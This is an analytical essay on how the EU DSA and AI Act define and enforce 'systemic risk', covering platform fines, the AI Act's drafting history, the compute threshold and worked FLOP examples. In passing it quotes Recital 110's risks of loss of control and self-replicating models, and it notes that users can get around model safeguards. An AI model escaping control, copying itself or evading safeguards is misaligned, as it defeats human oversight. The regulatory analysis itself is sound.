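The Temu fine was the first for an inadequate risk assessment. RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026) reported the Commission's view that the marketplace had not diligently identified, analysed and assessed the systemic risks of illegal products. In its preliminary findings of July 2025, the Commission had criticised Temu for relying on general industry information instead of data about its own marketplace. In October 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan that, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), requires Temu to carry out a risk analysis tailored to its platform, use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards work, and examine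 whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods. The Commission's new case, from November, concerns the safeguards themselves.

AliExpress received the largest fine. The June 2025 preliminary findings in its case concerned how it assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products, so the fine probably has the same basis.

The February findings against TikTok concern features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok did not adequately assess how these could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults. An EU official told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that multiple assessment reports had serious shortcomings. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported in July that Meta now faces similar accusations.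 The Commission is also investigating X's recommender systems and its chatbot, Grok.

The fines for breaches of the risk duties therefore concern illegal goods, as far as we can tell, and the best-developed cases about lawful content concern mental health. Enforcement has proved harder for risks to elections. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, after a disputed presidential election in Romania, but its list of enforcement steps showed no findings from them by early November 2026. There is no test for damage to an election comparable to buying a toy and checking whether it breaks the law.

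### Who decides what counts as a risk

Griffin argues that the DSA leaves political choices to companies. Policymakers who disagreed about what was wrong with platforms could still agree that platforms created risks. That agreement got the law passed, but it didn't settle their disagreement. Companies now have to decide which of an almost endless number of risks to address, how to measure them and which remedies to use. They have an obvious reason to prefer cheap remedies. For example, a platform might take a tool that hides videos advertisers dislike and present it as a child-safety measure. Because regulators and researchers rely heavily on the companies' own data and reports, they may come to see the problem as the companies do.

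Griffin's other main objection is that the language of risk makes these choices look technical. Suppose a platform changes its recommender system so that people see less political disinformation, but also less independent news. Whether this is an improvement is a value judgment that experts can't settle by measurement. Each assessment also covers only one company. Each large platform could justify a ban on sexual content as protection for children. If they all ban it, sex workers and LGBT people may have no prominent place left to discuss their lives, and a single company's assessment would probably not address that.

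The evidence since 2025 supports part of this critique. The published scores are hard to check, and the reviews by Watolla, ECNL, and Liberties and EPD all found too little information on how companies reached their conclusions or whether their safeguards worked. But Griffin also thought the threat of lawsuits could push the Commission towards safe interpretations of the law. The November case against TikTok hardly fits that view. A Commission official told journalists that it was "addressing a business model" built mainly on user engagement. We don't yet know whether the findings will become a final decision or survive in court.

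Lawmakers can also settle a contested question themselves. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that their TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. If it passes, elected politicians will have openly decided the question, and companies will have a specific rule to follow rather than having to interpret what counts as a risk.

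Griffin accepts that more public control has its own dangers when the subject is speech. The Commission often works through dialogue and voluntary commitments. Free-expression advocates worry that officials could use this dialogue to press platforms to suppress lawful posts, without publishing an order that the people who wrote them could challenge. Even a well-meant demand to remove more hate speech can lead to stricter automated filters, whose mistakes disproportionately affect marginalised groups. The protection of minors is also open to abuse, because some politicians regard any information about LGBT identities as a threat to children. The US government goes further and describes the DSA as akin to censorship.

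The Board replied to some of this in its 2025 report, warning that excessive moderation by platforms can itself endanger freedom of expression. Scott regards such passages as a tactical answer to the American criticism, but they have a basis in the law. Article 34 includes freedom of expression among the rights at risk, and Article 35 requires platforms to consider it when they choose safeguards. Officials also stress that in the TikTok case, the videos could stay online and TikTok would change how it recommends them.

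This only partly answers the charge of censorship. Someone must decide which subjects are harmful before a platform can break up a run of videos on them, and a government that began by listing dieting and sadness could later add protest. Recommendations based on what users say they want would reduce this danger, because neither the company nor the Commission would need to draw up such a list.

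## How the term entered the AI Act

Negotiators gave the AI Act its own category of systemic risk in the autumn of 2023, about a year after the DSA became law. They took much of the wording from the DSA, a declaration from an international summit on AI safety, and a G7 code of conduct. The way they combined these documents helps explain why bioweapons and discrimination appear in the same recital.

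### From AI systems to foundation models

The Commission wrote its 2021 proposal mainly with narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images. It asked little of companies that supplied models to others, as Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. A recital grouped "pre-trained models" with software tools and network services, and called on their suppliers to cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers of AI systems.

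The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, was the first to take up general-purpose AI. Its approach changed as its presidency passed to a different country every six months. Slovenia explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, and France then added a new title on it. Under the Czech presidency, the Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position still regulated AI by its use. Providers of general-purpose systems would have some of the duties for high-risk AI if customers might put their systems to high-risk uses, unless the providers' terms forbade those uses. The Commission would settle the details later.

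The European Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it proposed an article on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. These duties would have applied to every foundation model, regardless of how powerful it was.

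Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, regard Parliament's approach as more rights-centred than the Commission's. They draw on an account by Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of Parliament's negotiators, who says Parliament wanted the law to cover the whole chain from model to finished product. Developers could then address problems such as language bias early, whatever customers later did with the model.

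Some policy researchers were already discussing "systemic risks" from general-purpose AI, but they used the term differently. According to Gstrein and colleagues, a 2023 report by Maham and Küspert sorted the risks into three groups. It placed discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy under unreliability and lack of transparency, and cyberattacks under misuse. Its "systemic" group covered only the effects of a few powerful companies controlling the technology, such as centralised power and a narrowing of political views. Most of the dangers that people now debate under the AI Act's category would have fallen outside that group.

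### The tiered plan

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. At one of these, in early October 2023, the Commission suggested treating foundation models in two tiers. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reports, citing unnamed Commission sources, that all foundation models would follow good practice on matters such as documentation and testing, and those with a "significant impact" would also undergo evaluations or outside audits. The sources didn't yet know how to separate the tiers, though one thought that size could be a criterion. Gulf News reported that month that the plan resembled the DSA's tiers and that negotiators wanted to spare start-ups.

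Spain, which held the Council presidency, turned the idea into three tiers. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement, all foundation models would have transparency duties and "very capable" ones would have more. The third tier covered general-purpose AI "at scale". In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked the negotiators to drop this tier, arguing that nobody had identified a specific risk it would address.

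After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on tiered rules seemed close. Tech Policy Press reported that Parliament had given up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models. The stricter duties would mainly affect the leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

But several governments objected. In mid-November, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* listed France and Germany among the opponents of stricter rules for what the presidency then called "high-impact" foundation models. On 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the law.

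Groups with different concerns opposed them. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, counted the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute among those calling for binding requirements. AI Now is best known for its work on corporate power and the harm AI already does, while the Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks. They could agree that the law should cover models without agreeing on which risks mattered most.

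### The last drafts and the deal

On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2023), replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". By 28 November the upper tier had its present name, models with systemic risk. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors, defines systemic risk quite differently from the final Act. The definition covers serious harm to society and to "products, capital and services", gives public health, public policy and national security as examples, and doesn't mention fundamental rights.

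Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, the day the final trilogue began, listed the same interests at risk as the final law, including fundamental rights. Parliament's June article and the DSA both mention fundamental rights, so either could be the source. Parliament's list also included the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but none of these is in the definition. Democratic processes appear only in Recital 110, which cannot impose duties.

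The negotiators dealt with general-purpose models in a first session of 22 hours, and agreed on the whole law late on 8 December. Agence Europe thought that Parliament's approach to models had prevailed, which is partly right because the law has binding rules. But Parliament had given up strict duties for every foundation model, and France, Germany and Italy got the codes they wanted, as a way for companies to comply with the law. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

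### A structure from the DSA

Kutterer argues that the rules on models follow the structure of the DSA, with basic duties for every company and heavier ones for a few. Kutterer also sees a practical resemblance between platforms, which filter what their users post, and model developers, who build in safeguards that limit what their models produce.

The negotiators also borrowed from the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of "gatekeepers" such as app stores. Under that law, a company that meets the criteria can still argue that it is not really a gatekeeper. A provider can similarly argue under the AI Act that its model poses no systemic risks, whereas a platform that disputes its designation under the DSA has to go to court. Kutterer suggests that negotiators may have let providers make this argument because so little was known about which systemic risks the most capable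 models posed.

The two laws differ most in how they decide what belongs in the upper tier. The DSA goes by the number of users. The presidency's draft of 28 November would also have counted users, since a model could qualify through either its capabilities or its reach. The draft presumed sufficient reach once a provider had made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and high-impact capabilities once training had used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

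By 6 December the negotiators had removed the separate test for reach and lowered the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. User numbers remained only as a factor the Commission could consider when deciding whether to designate a model on its own initiative. Kutterer traces the idea of a computing threshold to AI governance researchers, and quotes a July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 operations as a sign that a model might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The tiers resemble those of the DSA, but the main test for the upper tier came from researchers worried about dangerous models.

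### Where the words came from

The first sentence of Recital 110 states that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

According to the second sentence, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. They also depend on whether people misuse the model, how reliable, fair and secure it is, how much it can do by itself, which tools it can use, how the developer releases it, and whether someone could remove its safeguards. Fairness is therefore a factor in this sentence as well as a concern in the other two.

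The third sentence lists the specific dangers, which the lawmakers attribute to "international approaches". They do not name these approaches, but two documents from the weeks before the final negotiations closely match the text. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at its summit on 1 and 2 November, which the EU and 28 countries attended. The G7 issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code, in late October.

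The table compares phrases from the final AI Act, as published by the European Commission, with phrases from the earlier documents. The DSA phrases are from Article 34 as adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union.

| AI Act | Wording in the AI Act | Earlier document | Wording there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65) and Recital 110 | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | DSA | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" |
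| Recital 110 | "dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" | DSA | "dissemination of illegal content" |
| Recital 110 | "democratic processes, public and economic security" | DSA | "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security" |
| Article 3(64) | "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models | Bletchley Declaration | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |
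| Recital 110 | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration | The same |
| Recital 110 | CBRN: "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | Hiroshima code | The same |
| Recital 110 | "capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Hiroshima code | The same |
| Recital 110 | Models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" | Hiroshima code | The same |
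| Recital 110 | "harmful bias and discrimination" | Hiroshima code | The same |
| Recital 110 | "facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Hiroshima code | The same |
| Recital 110 | "chain reaction with considerable negative effects" | Hiroshima code | The same |

Some of these matches prove little by themselves, because any lawyer might write "negative effects" and the phrases about elections and public security are only similar. The match with the Hiroshima code is much stronger. The recital repeats all seven of the code's risks in the same order. Both texts also contain the odd phrase "an entire domain activity" and the words "design acquisition", almost certainly a slip for "design, acquisition".

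The recital rewords one phrase from the G7 code ungrammatically. The code refers to "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery", meaning the discovery of security flaws. The recital has "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled". Whoever reworded the phrase seems to have dropped the word "which". The mistake was already in the draft of 6 December and is still in the law.

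The comparison helps to explain how fundamental rights and catastrophic risk came to appear together in the AI Act. The Bletchley Declaration largely keeps them apart, covering fairness, bias and privacy in a paragraph on AI in daily life, and loss of control in another on the most advanced models. The Hiroshima code had already combined bias, privacy, self-replicating models and CBRN weapons in a single list. The EU's negotiators kept that list and added the Bletchley phrase about control to the front.

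The lawmakers blurred one distinction in the G7's list. The G7 asked companies to address all seven risks, "in particular systemic risks", which suggests that only some of the seven were systemic, but it didn't specify which. Recital 110 is about systemic risks from its opening words, so every item reads as a possible example. This makes the recital weaker evidence that the lawmakers considered bias and decided it was systemic. The same applies to weapons and self-replication, which also came from the G7's list.

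The last item, the chain reaction, is the part of Recital 110 closest to the older financial meaning of systemic risk, in which one failure causes the next, as in the bank example. The recital says a chain reaction could affect "an entire city", but it is only one of many dangers listed there, and the binding definition does not require one.

### What the negotiators wanted

The matching wording shows that the negotiators borrowed text, but not why. They may have wanted the law to agree with commitments the EU had already made abroad, and under the draft of 6 December the AI Office does have to take international approaches into account when it helps companies draw up codes of practice. They may also have wanted a list that both camps could accept, or simply needed text quickly. Kutterer, an informed outsider, guesses that the deadline, the fierce public debate about existential risk and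 the resemblance to risks under the DSA all "likely played a role".

The negotiators' statements from the time don't settle why the Act uses the word "systemic". In its note of 28 November, the Spanish presidency wrote that the Council and Parliament had focused on different parts of the AI supply chain but seemed to share "the same concerns and objectives". It explained how the thresholds would work, but not why it had chosen the word. After the deal, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that the law put rights and freedoms at the centre of AI's development. Carme Artigas, who negotiated for Spain, spoke of a global challenge for societies and economies. Both were talking about the whole law, and most of its rules don't concern systemic risk.

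The order of events is clearer. The definition of 28 November already required a link to high-impact capabilities but did not name fundamental rights. The negotiators then added rights to the binding text. Even if they copied the G7's list into the recital, that cannot be the only reason rights entered the category. The drafts don't show who asked for the addition or what they gave up in return.

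### From "and" to "or"

The definition changed once more after the deal. In the draft of 6 December, a systemic risk had to have a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach, and with" actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, rights and the other listed interests. In the final Article 3(65), as the European Commission publishes it, the impact can arise "due to their reach, or due to" such effects.

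The requirement of reach seems to have come from the presidency's earlier draft. On 28 November, "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" was one of several ways for a model to enter the upper tier, and a model with dangerous capabilities could enter without it. By 6 December the same words had moved into the definition of the risk, followed by "and", which made reach a necessary condition. This may have been an accident of hurried drafting, since the article on classification in the same text still refers to a model's "impact" under point (b), which no longer contains the test for reach.

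An invented example shows what was at stake. Suppose that a company licenses a powerful general-purpose model to 200 laboratories and nobody else. The model is good enough at biology to help someone make a virus spread more easily. Compare it with two popular chatbots, each with 50 million users in the EU. One gives women systematically worse career advice than men, and nobody foresees any serious harm from the other. Leaving aside the rest of the definition, the two versions give these results:

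| Model | Wide reach | Foreseeable serious harm | Draft ("and") | Final law ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory model | No | Yes | Outside | Inside |
| Chatbot that gives biased advice | Yes | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| Chatbot with no foreseen harm | Yes | No | Outside | Inside, if read literally |

The laboratory model has very few users, so under the draft its provider could have argued that the danger was not a systemic risk. Under the final law, a significant impact on the market can result from the foreseeable effect on public health. A pandemic would close shops and borders even if few people had used the model that helped to cause it.

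The third row is odd because a model could apparently qualify through popularity alone. But the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a provider could reply that if no harm is foreseeable, there is no risk to assess. Lawyers disagree about how the other parts of the definition limit these results.

Google had made a similar point about reach in October 2023, when it opposed using user numbers as a threshold. It argued that a model with few users could still have large-scale consequences if those users made decisions in critical sectors, and that people with bad intentions would look for a harmful tool whether or not it was popular. It also pointed out that companies only learn how many users a model has after releasing it, which matters for a law that expects testing before release. Google had an interest in fewer criteria and lighter rules, but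 the argument is sound. It is not known whether the argument influenced the change.

Research on the DSA supports the same view. Kutterer describes a study of disinformation during Russia's war in Ukraine that the Commission published in 2023. According to the study, the more dangerous a piece of content is, the smaller the audience it needs before the risk becomes systemic. The "or" in the AI Act can accommodate this reasoning, because severe effects can make up for a small number of users. If the Act had used "and" instead, a provider could always have argued that wide reach was also required.

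The change probably came during the technical meetings that followed the political agreement, since Kutterer still quotes the version with "and" in January 2024. It may have been a deliberate correction or part of a general tidying of the text. "Internal market" also became "Union market", and "its reach" became "their reach", which makes it clearer that the reach belongs to the models or their capabilities and not to the risk. The recital also no longer refers to "otherwise harmful content", which could have covered much lawful speech.

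A company may limit a model to a few customers precisely because it thinks the model is dangerous. Under the draft, limiting access could have put that danger outside the definition of systemic risk. The final wording avoids this perverse result.

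## The AI Act's definition, element by element

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in fewer than 60 words, and lawyers disagree about several of its phrases. The table splits the definition into its elements, using the European Commission's published wording.

| Element | Wording in Article 3(65) |
|---|---|
| Risk | "a risk" |
| Link to capabilities | "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" |
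| Market impact | "having a significant impact on the Union market" |
| Grounds for the impact | "due to their reach, or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" |
| Protected interests | "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" |
| Spread | "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" |

Hacker and colleagues treat the definition's main elements as cumulative, so a danger that lacks one of them is not a systemic risk, however serious it is. A provider therefore has to interpret each phrase before it knows which dangers it must assess.

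### Risk as probability and severity

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A 1% annual chance of an attack that would cost €500 million gives an expected harm of €5 million a year, as does a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a disaster that would cost €50 billion.

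The Act doesn't require providers to multiply severity by probability. A provider could treat the disaster as the more serious risk because a society would find it harder to recover from. It could also sort each into bands, as TikTok does under the DSA.

### Capabilities of the most advanced models

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative and rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model. It doesn't require any specific ability, such as finding security flaws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level in mind. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission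 bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission interprets "match or exceed" broadly and asks whether a model is among the most advanced. A strict reading might cover only the one or two models that hold the current records.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the definition recursive because it defines high capabilities only by comparison with what the leading models can do at the time. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, even though its risks and uses have not changed. If progress slowed and many models performed about equally well, it would also be unclear which were the most advanced.

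A relative standard has advantages. It did not require lawmakers in 2023 to list the abilities that would matter in 2026, which they could not have done. It also places the extra duties on the companies whose models are least familiar. But a model that helps people make weapons is just as helpful to them after another model surpasses it.

### Three readings of "specific to"

Hacker and colleagues identify three ways to read the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities:

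- **Kind of risk:** only the most advanced models pose this type of danger at all.
- **Level of risk:** older models may pose the danger too, but it is significantly greater in the most advanced ones.
- **Shared capability:** the danger comes from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can also do it.

These readings can give very different results for models that help with cyberattacks. Suppose an older model raises the chance of a major attack on European hospitals by one percentage point a year, and the attack would cost €500 million. The model adds €5 million of expected harm a year. A newer model raises the chance by six percentage points and helps attackers hit more hospitals at once, so the attack would cost €1 billion. It adds €60 million of expected harm a year. The middle row of the table gives the results for this case, and the other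 rows change only the harm from the older model. All the figures are invented.

| Harm added by older model | Harm added by newer model | Kind of risk | Level of risk | Shared capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €60 million | Systemic | Systemic | Systemic |
| €5 million | €60 million | Not systemic | Systemic | Systemic |
| €55 million | €60 million | Not systemic | Probably not systemic | Systemic |

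If the law is about kinds of risk, the older model's €5 million excludes the newer model's €60 million from the category, because both models pose the same type of danger. Hacker and colleagues object that this reading would exclude many types of risk that older models already pose. It would also leave Recital 110 with little purpose, since older models can show bias, spread disinformation and help find flaws in software.

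Reading the phrase as a level of risk avoids this problem, and Hacker and colleagues conclude that this reading fits the current law best. Article 3(2) makes risk a matter of degree, and under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

The last row shows the weakness of this reading. The newer model is as dangerous as in the row above, but its risk probably no longer counts because the older model is now almost as dangerous. A danger could therefore drop out of the category as cheaper models catch up, even though nobody is safer.

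The Act also doesn't specify which older model the provider should use for comparison, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose that expected harm rose by about half with each of six releases, from €5 million to €60 million. A provider that compared each model only with the one before might never find a significant increase, although expected harm had risen twelvefold.

The shared-capability reading would cover all three cases. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition like this, but they don't think the Act supports it. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if the term included ordinary text generation. They also cite the European Commission's guidelines, which support them only partly. Under the guidelines, a provider can show that its model poses no systemic risks by showing that it lacks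 high-impact capabilities. Less advanced models therefore normally fall outside the category, but this doesn't settle whether the provider of a leading model can ignore a danger that older models pose to the same degree.

Hacker and colleagues would rather change the law so that it defines systemic risk by the harm alone and sets out separately which models have extra duties, for instance by computing power, benchmark results, release date or company size. Lawmakers could then exempt small companies from those duties without implying that only leading models are dangerous. As a counterexample, Hacker and colleagues cite image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others.

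### Two readings of "Union market"

A systemic risk under the AI Act must have a significant impact on the Union market, meaning the EU's single market. The DSA has no such condition. Hacker and colleagues distinguish a narrow reading, under which only economic or commercial effects count, from a wide one. On the wide reading, the Union market is both a place of trade and a legal order made up of rules that include fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights is itself an impact on the market.

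Suppose the newer model helps with two attacks. In one, hackers stop card payments in three countries for two days and shops lose €900 million. In the other, they break into the phones of 4,000 journalists, judges and activists and copy their messages. Replacing the phones costs €2 million, a trivial sum in the EU economy, but the attack violates the privacy of thousands of people and may frighten sources away from the press. On the narrow reading, only the attack on payments has a significant market impact, while on the wide reading both attacks could have one.

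The text doesn't settle the matter. Under Article 3(65), the market impact can arise "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, so lawmakers must have thought that harm to rights could affect the market. But as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge, someone still has to show a separate market impact. They base the wide reading mainly on the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights and on its rules for high-risk uses, many of which have little to do with commerce. Palumbo reaches a similar result by arguing that, because both the DSA and the AI Act rest on the EU's power over the single market, there may be no real difference between a risk "in the Union" and a risk to the "Union market".

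The wide reading, however, counts every large violation of rights as a market impact. The words "Union market" then exclude almost nothing, and judges are usually reluctant to treat part of a definition as having no effect. The narrow reading excludes less than it first appears to, because many violations of rights cost money. For example, biased hiring software keeps suitable people out of jobs and leaves employers with worse staff.

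The Commission quotes the phrase in its guidelines without choosing between the readings. Hacker and colleagues propose that new guidelines or a new recital confirm that the impact need not be purely economic. They also propose that lawmakers eventually delete the requirement.

### Reach, negative effects and the value chain

The market impact can come from a model's reach or from its negative effects, a choice the negotiators made late in the drafting. The effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider has to assess foreseeable dangers even if they haven't harmed anyone yet. The provider doesn't have to consider every imaginable disaster, but the Act doesn't explain how much evidence makes a harm foreseeable.

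The last element concerns the value chain, which runs from the company that trains a model, through the companies that build it into products, to the people who use those products. If 300 companies sell programming tools built on one model, and the model tends to write code with the same security flaw, that flaw could end up in software from customers of all 300 companies. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread and contrast it with the horizontal spread of content among a platform's users. A risk meets this element if it "can" spread in this way, even if it has not yet done so.

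This element is harder to apply when a single user could cause the harm. If someone plans an attack with the developer's own chatbot, nothing passes along a chain of companies, so a provider might argue that the risk falls outside the definition. The best reply is that every product built on the model may give its users the same help, so the ability spreads at scale even if only one person uses it for an attack.

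### Two routes into the upper tier

A provider must assess the dangers covered by the definition only if its model falls into the upper tier under Article 51. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in that tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Recital 111 describes training computation as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities when the Act took effect, and states that people may understand the full range of those capabilities better after release.

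Carey goes further and overstates the problem, arguing that nobody can identify high-impact capabilities until a model is on the market or developers have begun to work with it. The presumption allows the Act to apply before anyone can test the finished model. The Commission's guidelines ask providers to estimate their total computation before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission treats that run as the start of the model's life cycle and any later development by the same provider as part of the same model.

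The second route is designation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria it must consider, which start with:

- the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Act, the annex continues with:

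- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use
- impact on the internal market through reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end-users

The European Commission has indicated that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Carey notes that the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give each criterion, or whether the Commission must consider all of them.

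Designating a model for its reach is hard to reconcile with the definition of systemic risk. If the Commission designated an older, weaker model because 50,000 businesses use it, the provider would have to assess the model's systemic risks. But Article 3(65) limits these to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model may not have, so the provider could argue that it has nothing to assess. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact through reach as enough, but a recital can't override the definition.

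### Calculating the computation

The European Commission gives a formula for the computation used to train one common type of language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of floating-point operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the result is:

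6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

This is 20% above the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

Providers can also calculate the figure from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the average share of that speed it achieves. For example, 10,000 chips running for 35 days at 40% of a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second each also perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

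If the company trained the same model on 8 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. But the company must also count other computation that improves the model, such as fine-tuning and generating training text that is not publicly accessible, including text it later discards. Suppose another model with 200 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best tenth as part of its 8 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 operations and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold.

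Providers can leave computation for safety tests out of the count, along with computation for failed experiments that only add to the researchers' knowledge. They can also leave out the training of a larger parent model in distillation, a method in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's output. A small model could therefore gain much of the parent's ability without most of the computation behind that ability being counted.

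The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could report 9.6 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was almost 1.25 × 10^25.

### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model should not be in the upper tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must show that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risks.

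One way a provider can contest the presumption is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't complete, along with details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question.

A provider could also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risks. The Commission will not accept safeguards as support for that argument. A leading model that refuses every question about weapons therefore stays in the upper tier, and the refusals count only later, when the provider shows how it has reduced the risk.

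Hacker and colleagues disagree with the Commission, arguing that high-impact capabilities can't be enough by themselves because a leading model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose a systemic risk. The Commission's position is more prudent, since users can get around safeguards and sometimes remove them. If safeguards could exempt a model, its provider would no longer have to keep testing them.

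The provider keeps its extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

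### Pressure to revise the threshold

The threshold was meant to capture only the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at this level cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Carey cites an estimate of around 25 models above the threshold in 2025.

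France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risk, also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

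In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold. By then, tens of models looked likely to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a new round of negotiations. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, though the Commission has some discretion over when that is.

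In the meantime, the Act presumes that a growing number of models far behind the most advanced ones have high-impact capabilities. Their providers can contest this, and the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations should therefore have a stronger case today than it would have had in 2023. But the Commission must still decide each case separately, and the provider must prepare the evidence.

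A higher threshold would cover fewer ordinary models, but it would also miss more of the dangerous ones. Hacker and colleagues note that computation has become a less reliable guide because of more efficient training and advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Carey adds that developers may use more computation when a model answers questions, which can increase what it does without adding to the training total. Benchmarks could help identify both ordinary models above the threshold and dangerous ones below it, and Recital 111 calls for them to supplement the threshold.

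### The concept in the two laws

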